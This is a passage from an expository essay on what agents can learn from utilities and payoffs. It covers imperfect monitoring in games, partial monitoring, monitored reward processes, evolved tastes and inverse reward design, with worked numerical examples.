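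where *p* is the probability of a good signal when both work and *q* the probability when only one does. In the example this is 2 − 0.1/0.3, or about 1.67, and greater patience doesn't raise it. If each received the 2 or −1 directly, a partner who got −1 would know that the other had shirked. They would never punish by mistake, and sufficiently patient partners could keep the full 2.

Wolitzky warns that payoffs that depend only on a player's own action and the signal do not always exist. If a good signal were equally likely whether or not a player's partner shirked, no such payoffs could average 2 in one case and −1 in the other. The theorist would have to let her see a payoff that revealed her partner's action, or give her one she never saw, as happens to the emigrant without her lamp.

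The other warning is that a theorist who compares signals, meaning to vary only their reliability, may also change what the partners receive. If *p* fell from 0.9 to 0.8 while the averages stayed the same, the payoffs for working would have to change from 3 and −7 to 5 and −10.

In other models, the payoff is the signal. *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Laclau, 2012) studies players who see their own payoffs but not the actions of the neighbours who affect them. When any one player changes action, the neighbours can tell from their payoffs that something has changed. If players can also talk to each other and are patient enough, they can sustain every reasonable pattern of payoffs if and only if no two players have exactly the same neighbours. This is probably because two players with the same neighbours affect the same people, who may be unable to tell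 which of the two to punish.

### Preferences about what other people consume

Economists make a related assumption when they study what people believe after playing a game many times. In a **self-confirming equilibrium**, each player does what is best given their beliefs. These beliefs fit everything the player has seen, but they may be false about things the player's own strategy never reveals. The main results of *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) assume "observable payoffs", which means that if a player keeps the same strategy but gets a different utility, the player also sees something different.

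In their leading example, a player can take a safe payoff or enter one of two coin-matching games against opponents drawn from a large population. Let the safe payoff be 1.25. The small game pays her 2 for a match and 1 otherwise, and the large game pays 4 for a match and 0 otherwise. Half of the opponents in each game show heads, but she doesn't know this. The figures below are the lowest average payoffs she can't rule out for each option after years of playing the small game.

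| Option | True average | Lowest possible average if she sees her payoffs | Lowest possible average if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe payoff | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Small game | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Large game | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An extremely cautious player judges each option by the lowest average payoff consistent with her evidence. If she sees her payoffs, she stays in the small game because she has learnt how well it pays, while the large game remains unknown. Battigalli and colleagues prove that the more people dislike unknown probabilities, the more patterns of behaviour can persist in this way.

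The last column shows a variation in which her utility depends on the opponent's consumption, which she wants to be low but never sees. She therefore learns nothing from years of playing. For all she knows, she has lost every round, so she takes the safe payoff, and the general result about persistence no longer holds. An expected-utility maximiser would choose the large game in both cases, because backing whichever side she considers likelier gives an expected payoff of at least 2.

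Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of information feedback and selfconfirming equilibrium*, call observable payoffs a natural assumption that holds in many, if not most, applications. Their exception is people who care about others but can't fully observe what those others consume or earn. The gardener and the emigrant are also exceptions, because they care about places they can't see. Even when payoffs are observable, players learn their utility from what they see, and the assumption only guarantees that they see enough to do so.

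### Learning without seeing the loss

In **partial monitoring**, a problem studied in computer science, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and incurs a loss, but sees only a feedback symbol that may not reveal the loss. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight.

*Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) gives the example of a service that can answer each request with a weak artificial intelligence model or consult a strong one. If it serves the weak model's answer, it never finds out whether that answer was correct. Consulting the strong model reveals this, so the service may have to do so just to learn how often the weak one is wrong.

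Theorists sort such problems into four classes by how fast regret must grow with the number of rounds *n*. Regret stays at zero in trivial games and grows roughly as the square root of *n* in easy ones and as *n* to the power of two-thirds in hard ones. In hopeless games it grows in proportion to *n*, so the learner keeps losing about as much per round however long it plays.

A learner can sometimes work out losses that it never sees. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) studies the linear version of the problem, in which the signal and the loss are different functions of the same hidden list of numbers. For example, suppose there are two hidden numbers, *x* and *y*, whose averages don't change over time. One action has a loss of *x* and a signal of *x* + *y*, and another has a signal of *y*. If the two signals average 0.9 and 0.4, then the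 first action's average loss is 0.5. The learner can calculate this from its observations, without separate access to the loss, because it knows how the two are related.

Without any such connection, the agent has nothing to calculate from. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) describes a learner that chooses between two options and always receives the feedback 0. Suppose the first option always succeeds and the second always fails in one environment, and the reverse is true in another. The learner sees the same feedback in both, so it behaves the same way. If it picks the first option in *k* of *n* rounds, its regret is *n* − *k* in the first environment and *k* in the second. These add up to *n*, so its regret is at least *n*/2 in at least one environment.

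*Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) uses the same independence in a proof. Its learner answers questions that may each have several correct answers. After each attempt it sees only one correct answer, so if its own answer was different, it can't tell whether that was also correct. In the proof, an opponent decides which other answers were correct only after the learner has finished. That choice can determine how many mistakes the learner made without changing anything the learner saw.

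### Rewards that a monitor may hide

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that an agent sees its reward after every action. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study a model without this assumption in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. The environment produces a reward at every step, but a separate process, the monitor, either shows the agent the true reward or shows it nothing. For example, if a human supervisor who gives the rewards goes home, the agent still aims to do what the supervisor would have rewarded. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) contrasts this with the partially observable problems of robot planning, where the hidden part is the state of the environment.

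The agent can sometimes act to see more. In one example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), it has to press a button, which carries a penalty, before it can see what coins are worth. Many learning programs explore by assigning a high value to anything unfamiliar. Such a program gives a small coin nearby the same high value as a large one further away, so it takes the nearer one. It never presses the button, and so never finds out that the large coin is worth more.

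Optimism causes a different problem when no action could reveal a reward. An optimistic agent usually adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action, proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times it has seen that action's reward. After 100 observations, the bonus is a tenth of what it was after one. But if the agent can never see the reward, N never grows, so the bonus never shrinks and the agent keeps trying the action without learning its reward.

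Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm instead makes the agent assume the worst about any reward it hasn't seen. The agent first tries to observe the rewards, so that it doesn't avoid ones that are merely hard to observe. They prove a limit on how much experience the agent needs to get close to the best policy for the worst case. They don't claim that it finds the policy that is actually best, because the agent can't distinguish between problems that differ only in the unseen rewards.

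They illustrate this with an agent that can move up to reach gold bars, right to reach a snake, or left to reach something it will never see. The unseen thing is either another snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. After enough attempts the agent stops going left, even if the treasure is there. If the snake, the gold and the treasure were worth 0, 6 and 10, an agent that maximised expected utility would go left if its credence in the treasure was above 0.6. But going left could never confirm or correct that credence, so the agent would have to get it from somewhere else.

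## Can a utility function carry information put there by evolution or a designer?

An agent that can never see what lies to its left could still have inherited a preference for going there. If earlier agents with that preference had more descendants, its utility function would contain information that its own observations never supplied. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits only what the agent can get by calculating from its observations, because the agent inherited the preference rather than calculating it.

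### What one life is too short to show

Suppose that people in a valley who live on figs have 1.1 surviving children on average, and those who live on tubers have 1.0, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each child has one parent and inherits that parent's tastes. A person would need records of about 1,570 lives on each diet to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, but her own experience covers only one life.

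Natural selection works on the whole population. If 5,000 people live on each food, the fig-eaters have about 500 more children in total, and chance typically shifts that figure by only about 100. The ratio of people who like figs to people who like tubers grows by a tenth each generation, so if the numbers start equal, it reaches about 117 to 1 after 50 generations. A descendant who prefers figs therefore makes the choice that the records of thousands of lives would support, without having seen those records.

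Her taste holds at most 1 bit about which food was better for her ancestors, because there are only two possible answers. The bit is in her utility function, which ranks figs above tubers. An outsider could learn nothing about either food from a single utility number, such as the 7 she gets from tonight's supper, unless he also knew the function. She may not know which food was better herself, since she could like figs without having any opinion about how they affect the number of children people have. A constructivist can accept all this and say that she inherited a preference.

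### Robson's two gambles

Evolution could instead have made people want only to have children and left them to work out what to eat. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, the economist Robson (2001) offered a reason why it did not. In Robson's model, an individual chooses repeatedly between two gambles whose probabilities are unknown. Each gamble yields an amount of food, which determines how fast the individual produces offspring.

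Suppose one hunting ground provides 4 units of food every day, while another provides 0 or 9 with equal probability. If the rate of producing offspring is proportional to the square root of the food, the first ground is worth 2 and the second only 1.5, although the second provides more food on average. A hunter whose utility is the square root of the food can keep a running average of the utility from each ground and settle in the one with the higher average. The hunter can do this without beliefs about probabilities or knowledge of how food affects births.

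Robson proved that a simple rule using the right utility function leads to the best choice whatever the probabilities are. He also proved that, conversely, any rule that always leads to the best choice must behave as if it contained that utility function. For example, a hunter who valued food in proportion to its amount would pick the second ground and have fewer children.

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, explains why the hunter should not just count children instead. A person eats thousands of meals but has few children, so anyone who judged the grounds by births would often choose wrongly. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example in which option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. People who try each once, pick whichever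 did better and toss a coin after a tie will choose B a third of the time. They average about 1.56 offspring from their final choice, while people born with a preference for A average 1.67.

The model assumes that the effect of food on births stays the same long enough to shape inherited tastes, while good hunting grounds move too often for anyone to inherit a liking for a particular one. Economists compare evolution to an owner who sets a manager's goals but leaves daily decisions to the manager, who knows the local conditions.

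Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, show how one utility function can combine local and ancestral information. Under their assumptions, adding a suitable term to fitness (the number of offspring, adjusted for quality) makes the individual choose as someone with both kinds of information would. Suppose that the best amount of fat to eat is uncertain, and that the loss of fitness grows with the square of the error. Local signs point to 10 units, and equally reliable ancestral experience points to 6. Someone who wanted only fitness and knew only the local signs would eat 10. If she also dislikes departing from 6, with a penalty that grows at the same rate, she will eat 8, the best estimate from both sources. If the ancestral evidence were three times as precise, the penalty should be three times as large, and she should eat 7.

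These models show that such tastes would have been useful, but not that any particular human taste arose this way. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson ignores relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Robson hoped to avoid the danger of "just-so stories", explanations invented to fit one phenomenon, by making the models general.

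### Tastes that correct mistaken beliefs

Robson's hunter has too few births to learn from. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, start from a different problem, which is that people misjudge the evidence they have. In their model, someone can accept or reject an option, such as a risky meal. She succeeds (by surviving to reproduce, for instance) with probability *p* if she accepts and *q* if she rejects. She sees an imperfect sign of each probability and turns it into an estimate. Success is worth 1 to her, failure 0, and the act of eating gives her an extra utility of *y*. She therefore eats if

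y + her estimate of *p* > her estimate of *q*

If her estimates were correct, the best value of *y* would be 0. She would eat only because she understood that eating helped her survive, and any pleasure in food would distort her decisions. When her estimates are wrong, the best *y* makes her indifferent exactly when *p* and *q* really are equal on average, given the signs she has seen.

In one of their examples, she sees *p* perfectly, and it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The true value of *q* is always 1/3, but the sign she sees of it is pure noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1, and she treats it as the true value. When she thinks that eating and not eating are equally safe, eating is actually better by 1/6 on average. The best taste for food is *y* = 1/3.

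| | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No taste for food | 50.0% |
| Taste worth 1/3 | 52.5% |
| Knows that *q* is always 1/3 | 55.6% |

The taste recovers a little under half of what she loses through ignorance. It can't recover more because it pushes her towards food by the same amount every time, whether the noise has made her too timid or too bold.

The crucial assumption is that she must use the same rule to interpret all evidence. If evolution could give her a separate, accurate rule for each kind of evidence, she would not need a taste for food. Samuelson and Swinkels defend the assumption by comparing two kinds of mutation. Some people like carrots slightly more than others do, and selection can favour the more successful people however complicated the effects of carrots are. Producing a brain with built-in knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects on the body would take far more trial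 and error. The single rule is deliberately extreme, but the argument needs only that people have fewer ways of interpreting evidence than there are kinds of situation.

A taste therefore doesn't show how good something was for one's ancestors. It corrects only the part of the thing's value that people misjudge, and only in close decisions. People would need no taste for something vital if they all understood its value perfectly. The correction also has to be stronger where people's evidence is less reliable. Samuelson and Swinkels mention blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds, perhaps because they would hardly ever have good evidence that they should blink. To work out what someone's tastes imply about the past, an observer would need to know how she forms beliefs, just as the emigrant's brother needed to know her starting credence.

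The best correction can also depend on what is within reach. If people judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well but underestimate the risk of famine, making them like steak more in general would send them on too many dangerous hunts. It would be better for them to like steak moderately but feel worse when a steak in front of them goes uneaten, so that they eat what is on the table without hunting recklessly. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why cashews are hard to resist in a bowl but easy to leave in the pantry.

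### When the ancestors' world has gone

Inherited information goes out of date, and the person who has it may get no warning. Suppose a new parasite reduces the average number of children fig-eaters have to 0.9, while tuber-eaters still have 1.0. If people who like figs outnumber the others by 1,000 to 1, the two groups will take about 66 generations to become equal in size, or more than 1,600 years at 25 years a generation. Until then, most people will still prefer figs, even though eating them now leads to fewer children.

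We can also express the loss in bits. If the taste perfectly indicates which food used to be better, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the order has since reversed, the taste provides about 0.28 bits of information about which is better now. If that chance is 50 per cent, it provides none, even if the taste is as strong as ever.

*Recent Developments in Evolution*, a set of lecture slides, gives the taste for sweet and fatty foods as an example of such a mismatch. A strong liking for these foods would have helped people survive where food was scarce, but many people struggle not to overeat where it is abundant. Samuelson and Swinkels accept this but think mismatch only partly explains inner conflict. In their model, the diner who wishes the steak were not there has a utility function that suits her environment.

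Rayo and Robson note that in modern times incomes rose while the number of children fell, so people now readily give up expected offspring for other things. This would be surprising if people valued food and comfort only as a means to having children. So someone who learns where her tastes came from need not adopt their original purpose. For example, she can decide that figs are bad for her and still see no reason to want more children.

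### Rewards that a designer finds by search

Designers of artificial agents can choose an agent's tastes directly. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which a designer judges its whole life. They defined the best reward function as the one that gives a particular agent the highest average fitness across a range of environments.

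In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a unit of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry. Water added no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one did best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

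The agent spent nearly all its time hungry, so the top row mattered most. That row penalises thirst by 0.04, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst. But some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agents did not eat often enough.

The food and water were in different corners in different lives, so each agent had to learn where they were. Water was equally useful in every life, and the reward function supplied that information from the start. Choosing one function out of 3,240 can convey at most about 11.7 bits, and some of those bits may be of little use. Singh and colleagues ignored the bottom row when they calculated the penalty because those states were so rare, so the value of 1.0 for being thirsty but not hungry is poor evidence that thirst was ever good for the agent.

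In a second experiment, the agents could open boxes, but no food appeared in them during the first half of their lives. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes anyway, so the agents practised on empty boxes and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Singh and colleagues found these rewards by trying every candidate, which would be impractical with many more candidates. Singh and others later studied rewards that a program learns, in *What can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020).

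### A stated reward as evidence of what its author wanted

A reward function written by a person may contain mistakes. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat the function as evidence about what its designer wants. In their example, a designer expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt, and tells it to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot then reaches lava, which she never thought about.

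The robot assumes that she chose a reward function that works well in the environment she had in mind. More precisely,

P(stated reward | true reward) is proportional to exp(β × the average true reward that the robot would earn in training if it followed the stated reward)

where β measures how good she is at writing reward functions. Suppose that she could have written a function that sends the robot round the grass or one that sends it across, and that the right choice is worth 2 units more to her than the wrong one. If β is 1, she writes the right one with probability 0.88. A robot that began with even odds about the grass and was told to go round should now be 88 per cent confident that she dislikes crossing it. It has gained about 0.47 bits.

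Training included no lava, so a reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour as one that rewarded it. The stated reward therefore provides 0 bits of information about lava, whatever number it assigns. The robot has an advantage because it can infer this, whereas a robot that takes the function literally treats the number as an instruction.

Knowing this is not enough to keep the robot out of the lava. If it thinks lava is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the designer, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises the average would drive across to save time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the robot plan for the worst reward function among a sample of plausible ones. In simulations, such robots entered lava substantially less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. Both kinds of robot did worse when the stated reward relied on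 a program that sorted all ground into grass, dirt or target. The literal robots went onto lava that the program had mislabelled as the target. The cautious robots faced a harder inference, because they had to find a simple reward formula based on raw sensor readings that matched training behaviour based on the program's labels. Another drawback of this caution is that the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava.

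The designers in these tests were simulated too, and the method assumed that their mistakes followed a simple pattern. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer more questions would be important. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the designer picks a reward function from a set of options and the robot updates its beliefs about the true one. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure in which the system asks the user about the states it is most uncertain about. Chatbot developers now often train a separate model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. This also treats what people say as evidence of what they want, and that evidence may not cover situations nobody asked about.

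### Can one convert utility into bits?

Some theorists have proposed that utility is itself a quantity of information. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun (2010), in *A Conversion Between Utility and Information*, set out three requirements for assigning utilities to events that have probabilities. Utilities must be real numbers, they must add up when events combine, and more probable events must have higher utility. Probabilities multiply when events combine, so a utility that adds must be a positive constant times the logarithm of the probability.

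If the constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, probability is proportional to 2 to the power of utility. An outcome with 3 more units of utility than another is 2³, or 8, times as probable.

The argument depends mostly on the third requirement, which ordinary beliefs and desires don't meet. Someone with a lottery ticket thinks losing is far more probable than winning, but doesn't want to lose. The requirement is more plausible if the probabilities describe what an agent tends to bring about. A good archer hits the target more often than she misses, so we can infer that she wants to hit it. Even then, the inference fails for an archer who wants to hit the target but rarely can.

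John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) starts from the utilities instead. We can use the same rule to turn any utility function over a finite set of outcomes into probabilities, then design a code that gives more probable outcomes shorter descriptions. The ideal length in bits is minus the logarithm of the probability. The table shows the results for three outcomes, before and after doubling every utility.

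| Utility | Probability | Description (bits) | Doubled utility | Probability | Description (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 6 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 2.46 | 2 | 0.06 | 4.11 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 3.46 | 0 | 0.01 | 6.11 |

In each half of the table, one more unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so maximising expected utility is exactly equivalent to minimising the expected length of the description of what happens. Theorists can therefore apply results about codes to problems about goals.

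But the agent ranks every lottery over the three outcomes the same way before and after the doubling, even though the gap between the best and worst outcomes grows from 3 bits to 6. Its preferences therefore don't determine how many bits correspond to a unit of utility. If we know an agent only through its preferences, we set that number by choosing the units.

It can be measured if the agent really does choose at random with these probabilities. If someone picks figs over tubers eight times out of nine, the utilities differ by 3 units under this rule. A more careful person with the same tastes might pick figs 64 times out of 65, for a gap of 6 units. The extra 3 units could reflect steadier choices rather than a greater liking for figs. The formula for the robot's designer represents steadiness separately, as β, but doubling her true rewards and halving β would leave its predictions unchanged.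 Separating how much she cares from how carefully she writes therefore requires other evidence or an assumption about one of them.

The bits in Wentworth's code also differ from the bits that a message or an inherited taste can provide. The gardener's utilities for a large grove and for no trees were 10 and 0, so the code would make the description of the large grove ten bits shorter than the description of no trees. Even if she took the whole code with her when she left the island, she could not learn from it which description was true.
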